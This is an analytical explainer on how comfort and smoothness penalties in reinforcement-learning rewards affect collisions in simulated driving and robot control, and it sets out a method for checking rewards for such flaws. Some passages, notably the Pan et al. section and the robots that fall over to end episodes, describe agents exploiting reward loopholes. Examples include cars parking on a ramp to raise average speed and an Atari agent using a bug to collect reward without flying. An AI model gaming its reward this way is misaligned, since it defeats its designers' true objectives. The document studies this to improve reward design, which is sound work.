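With steps of 0.1 seconds, the jerk penalty is w × 10/3 for each change of 1 m/s² in acceleration, where w is the penalty's weight. At the highest weight, 0.015, that is 0.05. Braking at 4.5 m/s² and then releasing the brake changes the acceleration by a total of 9 m/s², so the penalty is 0.45. A collision gives a reward of −1 and a successful merge gives 1, a difference of 2. Ignoring the smaller reward terms, full braking raises the expected reward if it removes a collision risk of more than 22.5%. At a weight of 0.00075, the penalty is only 0.0225 and the threshold falls to about 1%.

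Discounting makes collisions matter less. The discount factor is 0.99 per step, and at 25 m/s the car starts 4 seconds from the merge point and 8 seconds from the end of the controlled stretch. At the start, a collision at the merge point therefore counts as −0.67 and a success as +0.45, a difference of 1.12 instead of 2. The jerk penalty for braking immediately is barely discounted. If the car releases the brake after 2 seconds, the total jerk penalty is about 0.41, so full braking increases the expected return only when the collision risk is above about 37%.

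But the car seldom needs full braking. Braking at 1.25 m/s² for the 4 seconds before the merge puts it 10 metres further back, which will often be enough to fall in behind the other car. If it then regains the lost speed at the same rate, the jerk penalty for the whole manoeuvre is 0.25, so the manoeuvre increases expected reward when the crash risk is above 12.5%, or roughly 16% with discounting. The smaller reward terms penalise a car that has slowed down for being slower than its neighbours, but they also penalise a car that squeezes into a tight gap for being off-centre and for making the car behind brake.

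The car can also stop on the ramp, since braking from 25 m/s at 4.5 m/s² takes 69 metres and it has 100. The penalty for stopping is 0.5, plus 0.225 for applying the brake, which makes 0.725, compared with 1 for a collision. With discounting, the two penalties are 0.51 and 0.67. So even at the highest weight, if a collision were certain from the start, the car would score higher by stopping. If the risk were only 5% or 10%, carrying on could well be the best choice. The reward can therefore explain some collisions, but only ones that were unlikely while the car still had time to avoid them.

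The collision that Lin and colleagues describe doesn't look like one of these. The car had already started to slow down, and braking by a further 1 m/s² and releasing it later would have reduced the reward by 0.1. Lowering the chance of a collision by 5 percentage points would have made up for that. The other car was drawing ahead with little space between them, so braking harder would probably have lowered the chance by much more, unless it was already too late to brake. A policy that had learned this reward perfectly would most likely have braked harder.

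### One training run per weight

Imperfect learning is therefore a serious rival explanation. Lin and colleagues attribute the bumps in their curves to DDPG, which they say is not robust and may settle on a different suboptimal policy each time. They also appear to have trained only one policy per weight. The 19,000 test merges measure that policy's collision rate well, since no collisions in that many merges means the true rate is very likely below about 1 in 6,000. But a second policy trained with the same weight might have crashed more or less often.

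In robot-arm experiments, Hao trained ten arms for each collision penalty, each with a different random seed. When the penalty rose from 0.2 to 10, the average collision rate fell from 6.5% to 1.0%. Yet only three of the ten arms kept more than 20 mm away from the pillars, and only two still succeeded at least half the time when the pillars were at their widest. Someone who had trained only one arm might have concluded either that the larger penalty solved the problem or that it barely helped, depending on the seed.

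The jerk penalty may also have been easier to learn than the collision penalty. Every step gives the network information about jerk, but collisions are rare once the policy is fairly good. A network that estimates the jerk penalty for braking accurately but the risk of a collision poorly would brake too little, even if the reward favours braking.

Merging ahead of the nearest following car usually involved less jerk than dropping behind it, so if the heavier penalty had made the car take more risks, it would probably have merged ahead more often as the weight rose. It merged ahead more than 80% of the time, and that share didn't change much with the weight. This is weak evidence against increased risk-taking, because collisions may have been too rare to affect the share noticeably.

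The increase in collisions is probably not just chance, since it continued over a range of weights, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the reward and how much from the training. The exact weight at which collisions began, 0.00075, is less certain, and a designer who picked that weight from the Pareto front would be relying on one training run.

### Parking cars that turn more gently

Tanner (2022), in *Multi-Agent Car Parking using Reinforcement Learning*, tried a smoothness penalty as a way of making cars safer. Seven simulated cars drive to their assigned spaces in a car park that also holds 16 parked cars. A car gets 1 for parking and loses 1 for a crash, with smaller terms for time, reversing and movement towards its space. At each step it also loses

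(k/τ) × speed × turning rate

where τ is the length of an episode and k sets the weight. The penalty applies to turning at speed, not to jerk. A car can avoid most of it by slowing down before it turns, so it's reasonable to expect fewer crashes.

As Tanner raised k, the cars drove more slowly and turned less, but they crashed more often. Tanner's explanation is that the penalty discourages the sharp turns a car sometimes needs to get out of danger. That is plausible, although the penalty only reduces the reward for a sharp turn and doesn't prevent the car from making one.

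The penalty for a sharp turn is fairly small at Tanner's usual setting. With k at 0.05 and episodes of up to 200 steps, ten steps of the sharpest turn at top speed reduce the reward by 0.0025 if speed and turning rate are scaled to a maximum of 1, or by 0.03 if the formula uses the simulator's own units, in which the maximums are 4 and 3. Crashing instead of parking reduces it by 2. Even the larger penalty would justify a swerve that lowers the risk of a crash by 1.5 percentage points. k would have to be much larger for the reward itself to favour many crashes. At moderate values, the more likely problem is that the penalty makes a good policy harder to find. Tanner repeated several other experiments two to six times and averaged the results, but mentions no repeats for this one.

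Another result from the same project bears on discounting in the merging experiment. When Tanner raised the discount factor from 0.92 to 0.9998, the crash rate with seven cars fell from 4.41% to 2.04%. At 0.92, a crash 20 steps ahead carries less than a fifth of its full penalty. Because the discount factor affects crashes this much, results from a sweep of comfort weights at one discount factor may not hold at another.

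### More recent driving studies

No driving study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied a comfort weight and reported crashes at each value. Some recent studies vary something close to that weight.

*Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a planner whose reward weights comfort at 0.15, progress at 0.9 and a collision at −1.5. Varying the weights changed performance only slightly on a benchmark of difficult scenes. Removing whole terms lowered performance noticeably, and removing progress lowered it most. These results are for overall performance, so they don't show how collisions changed.

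A reward for steadier motion may even prevent crashes when a car is skidding. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) trains a policy to recover when the rear of the car slides outwards, while also avoiding an obstacle. The reward has weights of 0.8 for safety, 0.2 for progress and 0.2 for extra terms that include stability, and the policy succeeds in 81.8% of runs. Of the changes tested, halving the weight of the extra terms reduced success the most. Raising the safety weight to 1.2 also reduced it, perhaps because the policy became too cautious. With only 100 test runs per policy, chance alone could shift a success rate of 82% by about 8 percentage points, so small differences mean little. It still makes sense that stability terms would help, because they keep the car controllable enough to steer around the obstacle, whereas a jerk penalty discourages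 the braking that a merging car needs.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues put hard limits on acceleration and jerk instead of changing the reward. They trained each version three times, for 2 billion steps each time, and tested it on 10,000 recorded traffic scenes. The ranges below cover the different ways they enforced each set of limits.

| Limits on acceleration and jerk | Cars that reached their goal | Cars that collided |
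|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Loose, at the extremes of human driving | 96.4–96.9% | 1.65–1.79% |
| Tight, for the comfort of seated passengers | 92.3–92.7% | 2.12–2.39% |

Collisions more than tripled under the loose limits and rose again under the tight ones. The reward still gave the cars the same incentive to avoid collisions, but they could no longer make some of the manoeuvres they had used to do so. More collisions after a smoothness measure therefore don't by themselves point to a bad reward, because gentler driving can make collisions physically harder to avoid. That can't explain much in the merging experiment, though, where the policy trained at 0.00075 drove smoothly and never collided. Chance in training also explains little of the increase under the limits. Collision rates varied between training runs by a standard deviation of at most 0.06 percentage points, so training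 needn't be as erratic as it was for Hao's robot arm.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) came closest to a real sweep of the penalty in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained one policy to drive many cars at once on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and gave each car its own random reward weights. The policy takes these weights as inputs, so it learns to drive across their whole range. At each step in which a car accelerates, brakes or corners at more than 3 m/s², it loses between 0 and 0.01 in reward, depending on its comfort weight. For a collision with another vehicle, it loses C × (1 + 0.1 × speed), where C is between 0 and 1.

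Some of these combinations penalize a collision less than a hard stop. Stopping from 10 m/s at the hardest available braking, 4 m/s², takes 25 steps and incurs a penalty of 0.25 at the highest comfort weight. A collision at 10 m/s incurs a penalty of 2C, which is smaller if C is below 0.125. Over the whole range of weights, the collision penalty is smaller in about 6% of combinations. The comfort term only matters if the obstacle is close, because the next braking level, 2.67 m/s², has no comfort penalty and stops the car in about 19 metres, compared with 12.5 metres for the hardest braking.

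Cars with a low collision weight did crash more. In 49% of collisions, at least one of the two cars had a collision weight below 0.1, but only about 19% of random pairs include such a car, so these pairs collided about four times as often as other pairs. Sisask and colleagues break collisions down by collision weight but not by comfort weight. If their training logs include both, a breakdown by comfort weight would show how crashes change with it, without the differences between training runs that make the merging result hard to interpret.

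## Does the same failure appear in robots and other control tasks?

Yes, but the failure is usually milder outside driving. If the penalties on effort or abrupt motion are too heavy, a simulated walking robot tends to learn to stand still or fall over, which does no damage in a simulator. Cases that would damage a real machine are rarer. There are few measurements, because much of the evidence comes from short remarks by researchers who encountered the problem and fixed it.

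### Robots that stand still

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to walk at whatever speed an operator commands. The reward consisted of penalties for missing the commanded speed and for effort and rough motion, including motor torque and joint speed. The robot moved unnaturally when the penalties on torque and joint speed were small, and stood still when they were large.

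There are two possible explanations. Either standing scores higher than walking, which would be a fault in the reward, or walking scores higher but the robot never learns to walk during training. Hwangbo and colleagues favour the second explanation and call standing a good local minimum, meaning a policy that scores better than any similar policy. A robot that hasn't yet learned to walk uses a lot of effort and makes little progress, so its score drops when it first tries to move, even if walking well would raise it.

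Their remedy was a penalty curriculum, which starts with small penalties and gradually raises them. They multiplied every cost except the one for the task itself by a factor k. It started at 0.3, and after each round of training they replaced it with

k^0.997

The factor reaches 0.5 after about 180 rounds and 0.9 after about 810, so the robot learns to move while the penalties for moving are small and refines its gait as they grow. On the real robot, the finished policy followed commands more accurately than the best earlier controller and used 30% less torque.

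The robot still walked under nearly the full penalties, so walking probably scored higher than standing even with those penalties. This isn't proof, because training can get stuck at walking as well as at standing. A curriculum ends with the same reward the designer would otherwise have used from the start, so it can help training find a better policy without changing which policy is best. If a driving reward favours a collision over a hard stop, raising the comfort penalty gradually would at most delay the problem.

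For another robot, the published figures are detailed enough to check whether standing was ever the best choice. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kg, with the reward

20·v\* − 20·abs(v − v\*) − 0.04·P

where v is the robot's forward speed, v\* is the target speed and P is the mechanical power of the motors. (The formula here leaves out two penalties, for drifting sideways and for turning.) A robot that stands still scores 0. One that walks at or below the target speed scores 20·v − 0.04·P. At the slowest target, 0.375 m/s, the finished policy used about 31 joules per metre, so the energy penalty cancelled only 1.2 of every 20 points earned by moving forward. The energy weight would have to be about 16 times larger before standing scored as well as this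 walk. Yet the robot first learned to stand still, at around round 500 of 15,000, and only then started to walk. Anyone who had stopped training at that point might have blamed the reward.

Training doesn't always get past this stage. In *Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions* (2021), Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared several controllers for the same model of robot. The simplest, a neural network that sets the motor positions directly, learned only to stand. At each step it received 3 for staying up, minus the square of its relative speed error and 0.037 times its cost of transport, which is the power it uses divided by its weight and the target speed. Further penalties discouraged tilting and sinking. A robot that stands upright has a relative speed error of 1, so it scores about 2 per step, while one that walks efficiently at the right speed scores nearly 3, so the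 reward favoured walking. The energy penalty is also unlikely to be the cause, because Yang and colleagues had already cut the penalty's coefficient to a tenth of its original value. They suspect that the optimisation landscape (how the score varies with the network's parameters) was too jagged for the search to find a good gait.

A simpler problem shows how an effort penalty can change this landscape. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, studied a motor that has to keep a pendulum upright. The cost at each step is

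α² + w·τ²

where α is the pendulum's angle from upright, τ is the motor's torque and w is the weight on effort. The policy has just one adjustable number, θ, and sets the torque to θ·α. The best value is about −0.1, which is roughly enough to cancel gravity. There is a second, worse minimum near 0, where the motor does nothing and the pendulum hangs down. Raising w makes the two minima more nearly equal compared with the values around them, so a search is more likely to settle in the wrong one. For a simulated humanoid, the equivalent is lying on the ground.

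A legged robot that won't move is useless, but its designer will notice straight away, and it is hardly dangerous because doing nothing is safe for it. A moving car or a flying drone can crash if its controller does nothing.

### Robots that fall over to end the episode

Another controller that Yang and colleagues tested learned to end its episodes early. This controller adjusts a built-in cyclic leg movement instead of moving the legs from scratch. They first trained it with an energy weight of 0.37 and no extra posture penalties. Falling ended the episode but carried no separate penalty. Early in training, the controller wasted so much energy that its reward was mostly negative, so ending the episode sooner gave a higher return.

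The weight of 0.37 doesn't look excessive for a robot that can already walk. The best controller in the study reached a cost of transport of 0.84, which gives an energy penalty of 0.3 per step, and it received 3 for staying up. But a robot that doesn't move forward gets a negative reward once its cost of transport exceeds 5.4. Cutting the weight to 0.037 raised that threshold to 54, and the robot then slowly learned to move forward, though on only three legs. Under the original reward, falling was therefore better than anything the robot had learned so far, but it was never the best possible behaviour. Hao's robot arm, which collided every time in early trials, probably failed for the same reason.

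Designers have good reasons to end episodes early, but doing so can also create new failures. Hämäläinen and colleagues found that ending the pendulum's episode once it tilted more than 2 radians removed the false minimum at hanging down, because the policy could no longer collect reward there. In a simulated humanoid, ending the episode when anything but the feet touched the ground also smoothed the optimization landscape. But with the pendulum's costs left unchanged, termination created a new false minimum at θ = 0.5. A controller with that setting pushes the pendulum further in the direction it is already leaning, so it quickly crosses the limit and the costs stop.

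They describe two fixes, a penalty for termination and a bonus for every step survived, and the designer must choose the size of either one. Hwangbo and colleagues used a termination cost of 1 and tuned all their other costs to suit it. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice by converting each cost c into a reward of e^(−c), which always lies between 0 and 1, but the search for a good policy can then take longer. This form also tolerates brief, large errors more, since a single bad step can lose at most 1 per term.

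Ending the episode can also be the best choice for an agent that has learned perfectly, as in the stop-and-go traffic example. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes one that isolates this case. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. It earns the most by continuing until time runs out in the version where every reward is +1, and by ending the episode at once in the version where every reward is −1.

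Freire and colleagues designed the task to test algorithms that learn from human demonstrations or preferences, not to study comfort terms. Some of these algorithms learn a reward from the data, and the sign of that reward can depend on details of the code. Of three implementations of one popular imitation method, two matched an expert when continuing was right but did worse than random when stopping was right. The third had the reverse problem. A designer who learns a reward from recordings of smooth human driving could therefore give the agent an incentive to end episodes, even if the designer never writes a negative reward.

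### The leap at the last moment

A robot that falls over on purpose fails its task in the simulator, so its designer is unlikely to put it on real hardware. It is more dangerous if the harmful behaviour counts as success. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, gave ANYmal 6 seconds to reach a target a few metres away. The task reward counts only at the end, during a final window of 1 second, and equals

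1/(1 + d²)

where d is the distance to the target in metres. The window has to be long enough for the robot to stop there and stand steadily. If it is too short, the robot learns to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. The simulator resets before the robot lands, while a real robot would crash.

This reward also penalised collisions, torque, joint acceleration, abrupt commands and foot acceleration. None of these penalties could discourage ANYmal's hard landing, because the episode ended before it happened. A time limit can therefore leave harm uncounted even if a reward penalises collisions properly. The driving examples differ because the crash itself ends the episode, so any rewards or penalties that would have followed are not counted.

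The same study also shows that penalties on effort and abrupt motion can themselves cause abrupt motion. Walking incurs larger penalties than standing, and the reward for arriving comes at a fixed time. With discounting, a penalty counts for less the later it comes, so the robot learned to wait and then run suddenly at the target. This follows from the reward and the discounting, so better training wouldn't remove it. Rudin and colleagues fixed it by adding a small penalty for moving slower than 0.1 m/s while more than half a metre from the target. The sudden run is less harmful than the leap because the robot stays on its feet, but people nearby would find it hard to predict.

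### What happens when the optimiser gets better

Better training should help if an agent stands still because it was poorly trained, but may make things worse if the reward is the cause. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the effect of optimiser strength. They wrote nine flawed rewards, each paired with a true reward, for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each flawed reward, and the largest had at least a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest.

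| Task | Flaw in the training reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Weight on health too small | No | No |
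| Epidemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | Penalty on rough movement too small | No | No |
| Atari | Extra penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of financial cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine rewards led to misalignment, meaning that the true reward fell, and in four of these the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size. In the clearest example, the policy controls a car merging onto a highway from a ramp, and simulated human drivers control the other cars. The true reward favours short commutes, but the training reward uses the average speed of all the cars. Policies with smaller networks merged and slowed the highway traffic slightly, while those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and kept it there.

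Suppose 20 cars are driving along the highway at 25 m/s and a merging car would slow everyone to 23 m/s. If it merges, the average speed of all 21 cars is 23 m/s. If it stays parked on the ramp, the average is 20 × 25/21, or 23.8 m/s, so parking scores higher. In the simulation, the parked car just never reaches its destination, but on a real ramp another driver could hit it from behind.

Fu and colleagues' robot stood still early in training and walked after training for longer, whereas the car merged when its network was small and parked when it was large. So inaction alone doesn't show whether a reward is faulty. It helps to compare the score for doing nothing with the score for doing the task well, as in the calculation for the A1.

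Pan and colleagues studied the opposite of the problem with comfort terms. In their traffic and Atari tasks, gentle motion was part of the true objective, and the flawed reward gave it too little weight. None of the nine rewards gave it too much, so the study provides no direct evidence that a heavy smoothness penalty makes agents unsafe, or that larger networks would exploit one.

Penalising acceleration too little did no harm in the main traffic results, but a separate test of methods for detecting bad policies may make this less certain. For that test, one of the researchers labelled policies as acceptable or problematic. Seven of the ten policies trained with a wrongly weighted reward on the merging road were labelled problematic, and the wrong weight was probably the one on acceleration. The labels came from comparing the policies with each other, though, so they don't show that larger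 networks did worse.

In the Atari task, the true reward was for surviving as long as possible while moving smoothly. When the training reward penalised rough movement too little, using larger networks did no harm, but training for longer eventually did. The true reward rose at first along with the training reward, then fell.

The other Atari reward favoured staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and it produced another form of inaction. Larger networks mostly flew better and survived longer, which also raised the game score. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, so they collected the survival reward without flying.

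Wrong weights seem to have done less harm than wrong or missing quantities. Only one of the four wrongly weighted rewards led to misalignment in the main results, compared with four of the other five. If this holds for driving, a collision penalty that is somewhat too small would be less dangerous than none at all. But nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the result depends on how far off the researchers set each weight and what they counted as the true reward. In the glucose task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and the result counts as misaligned only because the true reward was the expected cost of treatment.

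### Do motion penalties make robots worse at recovering?

A robot that moves too gently to catch itself after a push would be a closer parallel to the car that brakes too gently. Hwangbo and colleagues report something similar with a separate policy they trained to get ANYmal back on its feet after a fall, which requires fast, forceful movements. The policy worked on the first attempt on the real robot, but it reached a 100% success rate only after they relaxed the limits on joint speed. They don't give the earlier success rate, so the size of the effect is unknown. Their walking policy, trained with penalties on torque and joint speed, stayed upright through several pushes in a 40-second demonstration. They report no version trained under lighter penalties, so we can't tell whether such a version would have withstood harder pushes.

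*Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) seems to show a much larger effect in a newer robot, which has four legs with wheels for feet. The study trained one policy for rough ground and another for flat ground, with heavier penalties on abrupt commands, joint acceleration and uneven effort between the legs in the flat-ground policy. In simulation, the flat-ground policy climbed stairs with steps up to 7 cm high at least 90% of the time, compared with 23 cm for the rough-ground policy.

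But the flat-ground policy had also trained on fewer stairs and easier terrain, received different information about past movements, and had twice the reward for following commands. Relative to that reward, the penalty on joint acceleration was the same, and one of the two penalties on abrupt commands was lower. The other, on action curvature, was two and a half times higher. It penalises sudden changes in the rate at which commands change, but largely spares steady changes. So the gap in climbing ability can't be attributed to the smoothness penalties. A fair test would change only those penalties and give each robot the same stairs and pushes.

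Matsuzawa and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on the curvature penalty and got the opposite result. When they lowered the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 and left the rest of the flat-ground setup alone, two of three training runs collapsed, producing robots that oscillated and didn't move forward properly. The third learned to roll on its wheels. When they also lowered the penalty on uneven effort, all three runs learned to roll without collapsing. With only three runs per setting, this tentatively suggests that the combination of weights caused the problem, rather than a light smoothness penalty by itself.

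With the flat-ground policy, the robot also completed a 2.8 km outdoor course six times without overheating. The policy lifts the feet regularly, which spreads the load. With the manufacturer's controller, a hip motor reached 86 °C after 1.4 km and the robot shut down.

Motion penalties don't have to prevent agile movement. How much they limit a robot depends partly on the task reward they accompany. Rudin and colleagues trained the ANYmal robot on two versions of a task, with the same motion penalties at the same weights. One version rewarded it for keeping to a commanded speed throughout, and the other for being at the target at the end. With the speed reward, the robot could reliably cross gaps of only 0.15 metres, while with the target reward it could jump 1.2 metres. Slowing down and leaping forward reduced the speed reward but not the target reward.

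Removing such penalties can also make a robot less safe. When Fu and colleagues left out the energy penalty, all the policies made the simulated robots tap their feet at high frequency, which could burn out a real robot's motors. One of the robots fell off the terrain after 4 seconds.

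## How can a reward be checked for this flaw, and what do published driving rewards show?

A designer can test a reward by scoring a few possible drives and checking whether the ranking makes sense. Knox and colleagues published a method based on this idea in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023 and applied it to published driving rewards. Under most of the rewards they could test, a drive that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked. Comfort terms did not cause this. The test as they ran it would probably miss a bad comfort term, because a parked car is perfectly smooth, but choosing different drives fixes that.

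### The eight checks

The method has eight checks. The right-hand column below adds an example of how each problem could arise with a comfort or smoothness term, or with the penalty that should outweigh it.

| Problem | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for behaviour the designer thinks will help, instead of for outcomes | A penalty for changing lanes |
| Wrong order | A drive that people agree is worse scores higher | Hitting a pedestrian scores above a hard stop |
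| Wrong risk tolerance | A gamble that people would refuse scores higher than the safe option | A one-in-ten risk of a collision scores above a hard stop |
| Loopholes | Trained policies misbehave in a way that raises the return | A robot falls over to escape energy penalties |
| Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something people care about | No collision penalty |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | Penalties on braking and on acceleration both count the same stop |
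| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until the trained agent behaves well | Raising the comfort weight until the ride looks smooth |
| Incomplete description | A paper omits the reward, discount factor, time step or rules for termination | A jerk penalty "per step" with no step length |

Failing any of the first five checks means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last three is only a warning. An earlier version of the paper also treated missing outcomes as a warning. Most of the checks need no training, but the check for loopholes starts from bad behaviour that a trained policy has already shown. The designer edits the recorded drive just enough to remove that behaviour, then compares the returns of the original and edited drives. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

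Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and studied ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and termination rules, so they had to get the missing details from the researchers.

### A crash halfway, or a parked car

To check how rewards rank drives, Knox and colleagues compared two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. They added up the rewards without discounting and, where a paper left details unspecified, assumed that the moving car drove well and avoided unnecessary penalties.

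The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards. The tenth paper's simulator doesn't seem to allow collisions. The nine rewards date from 2017 to 2020 and include those for LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and CIRL, which learns partly from human driving and follows commands such as "turn right".

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Term resembling comfort or smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
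| Crowds (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −0.1 for each step with any acceleration |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | None |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | −0.5 × squared steering angle |
| Town, CARLA's original reward | 501 | 0 | None |
| Town, following commands (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | Penalty for steering against the command |
| Town, choosing manoeuvres | 175 | −3,711 | None |
| Town, following a planned path | 599 | 25 | None |
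| Highway | about 670 | 0 | −0.25 for each lane change |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | None |

The crash scores higher than the parked car in seven of the nine rows, all except the first two. One of those seven rewards is for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but the other six are for ordinary driving. For LeTS-Drive, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the impact speed. The reward formula gives −2,342, and their later results match that figure.

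The main cause is that rewards for progress add up over the drive while the collision penalty counts once. In the roundabout task, the agent earns 4.9 for each tenth of a second at 5 m/s and loses 11 for a collision, including 1 for leaving the lane, so a collision cancels the reward from about 0.2 seconds of driving. CARLA's original reward gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 for the worst possible collision damage. Discounting would not help any of the seven, because it shrinks a penalty at the end of a drive more than the progress rewards before it.

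This doesn't mean the trained cars would crash on purpose. A completed roundabout drive earns 1,225, so a car that crashes halfway loses the 612.5 it would have earned on the rest of the route, plus the explicit penalty of 11, for a total of 623.5. The lost reward acts as an implicit safety penalty, but it shrinks as the route runs out, so a crash in the last few metres loses little more than the explicit 11.

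### How much risk makes driving worthwhile?

Ranking a certain crash below staying parked is a low bar. To test the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues asked how safe driving has to be before it scores as well as staying parked. Let p be the probability of completing the drive and 1 − p the probability of crashing halfway. The *indifference point* is the value of p at which

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

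where G is the return of each drive. A car that completes a larger share of its drives scores higher by driving. On a route of length L, the indifference point corresponds to

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × L

kilometres per crash. The 0.5 is there because each crash happens halfway along the route.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the formula with a 1 km route and returns of 10 for success, −5 for staying parked and −10 for a crash. Then p is 0.25, so driving has a higher expected return than staying parked if the car completes more than one drive for every three crashes, or travels more than 0.83 km per crash.

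Adding a comfort term that subtracts 2 over a full drive and 1 over half of one changes the returns to 8, −5 and −11, and raises p to 6/19, or about 0.32. The car must now cover 0.96 km per crash before driving is worthwhile. The comfort term makes the reward look safer because it penalises driving but not staying parked.

The intersection reward gives 0.11 km per crash and LeTS-Drive gives 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated crash rates for American drivers from collisions reported to the police, and multiplied the rate for 16- to 17-year-olds by 37 to represent drunk driving. Under LeTS-Drive, the strictest of the nine rewards, driving is still worthwhile for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often per kilometre as a drunk 16- to 17-year-old.

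That comparison is rough. The LeTS-Drive figure assumes a 40-metre route and a speed of 1.35 m/s, about walking pace, and many bumps at that speed would never be reported to the police. The comparison also depends on what a parked car scores. The −120 is a time penalty for sitting in the simulator for 120 seconds. For the highway task, Knox and colleagues assumed that a car could score 0 by not setting out. Under that assumption, even a perfect LeTS-Drive trip, which scores −31, would be worse than staying parked. The intersection result is less sensitive to the parked car's score. If staying parked scored 0 there, the threshold would rise only to about 0.26 km per crash, compared with roughly 2,000 km for the drunk teenager.

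### Did comfort terms cause any of the failures?

No. All the terms in the table's last column lower the moving car's return, so removing them would make the crash score even higher.

The steering and lane-change penalties are also too small to matter much. For the roundabout, Knox and colleagues set the steering penalty to zero by assuming that the car steers straight. For the penalty to make crashing score lower than staying parked, the steering angle would have to average more than 3 radians (over 170 degrees) until the crash, far more than a car's wheels can turn. In the highway task, lane changes subtract about 2 from a return of roughly 670. CIRL's steering penalty would have to average 56 per step to reverse the order, and it applies only when the car steers against its command.

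Only LeTS-Drive has a term that its designers labelled "smoothness", and it passes the test. Removing that term would lower LeTS-Drive's threshold from 1.02 to 1.00 km per crash.

### Choosing drives that test the comfort term

To check whether a comfort term makes a collision worthwhile, a designer needs to compare two moving cars, one that brakes hard for a pedestrian who might step out and one that keeps its speed. The indifference formula still works, with the hard stop in place of the parked car. For the earlier stop from 20 m/s in 40 metres, with a comfort weight of 0.01 and a collision penalty of 10, it again gives a threshold of a one-in-ten collision risk. The designer can then ask people whether they would accept that risk.

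Suppose that a car in LeTS-Drive stops for someone and sets off again, which takes 20 steps of acceleration and delays it by 5 seconds. This adds a smoothness penalty of 2 and a time penalty of 5. A collision halfway through the drive, at average speed, loses 2,326 but avoids about 16 in later penalties. Braking then gives the higher expected reward when the risk of a collision is above 0.30%. Without the smoothness term, the threshold would be 0.22%, so the term slightly discourages braking here, even though it improved the result in the comparison with a parked car.

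The roundabout reward does better on this test than on the previous one. Waiting 5 seconds reduces the total reward by only 5, because the car can still finish the route in time and collect the same reward for speed. Halfway round, stopping is worthwhile if the risk of a collision is above 0.8%. Near the end, the threshold rises to about 45% because there is little future reward to lose. The steering term does not affect a straight stop. A one-second swerve at half a radian would reduce the total reward by 1.25, still much less than a collision would.

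### Is comfort something people want, or only a hint?

Knox and colleagues distinguish between reward terms that measure outcomes people want, such as a short journey or a low fuel bill, and shaping terms, which reward behaviour that usually goes with good driving. This distinction could excuse a comfort term even when that term discourages braking.

Trading one wanted outcome for another can be sensible. For example, a fuel penalty discourages accelerating, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. But if the penalty is weighted correctly, it should hardly affect the number of collisions, because avoiding one is worth far more than the fuel. A shaping term lacks this protection, because optimising it can make the overall result worse. A penalty on lane changes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably, and avoiding the lane change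 has no benefit in itself.

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, and two more arguably did. Eight of the ten papers they studied in detail used shaping, and none of these separated it from the true reward or guaranteed that it was safe.

Some comfort terms count as shaping and others do not. Knox and colleagues include passengers' experience among the outcomes that matter, and they judge that LeTS-Drive's reward, which has a smoothness term, contains no shaping. But they count the roundabout reward's penalty for not steering straight as shaping. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) suggest asking repeatedly why each objective matters until the answer is something people value for itself. In their example, "drive safely, drive smoothly" becomes "minimize collisions, minimize passenger discomfort".

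Comfort therefore seems to be a true aim, but a penalty on acceleration is only a stand-in for it. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes later than a passenger would like. The car stops safely, but the passenger is briefly afraid that the driver hasn't noticed the danger. An acceleration penalty does not measure that fear and can even encourage late braking, as in the earlier stopping example. A better measure of comfort would penalise driving straight at a pedestrian, so it would conflict with safety less often.

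Shi and Knox propose passenger satisfaction as a measure of discomfort, and peak acceleration or jerk as a measure of collisions. The collision measure works for hitting a wall but poorly for hitting a pedestrian, because that impact barely slows the car. An emergency stop can therefore score as a worse collision than hitting a pedestrian.

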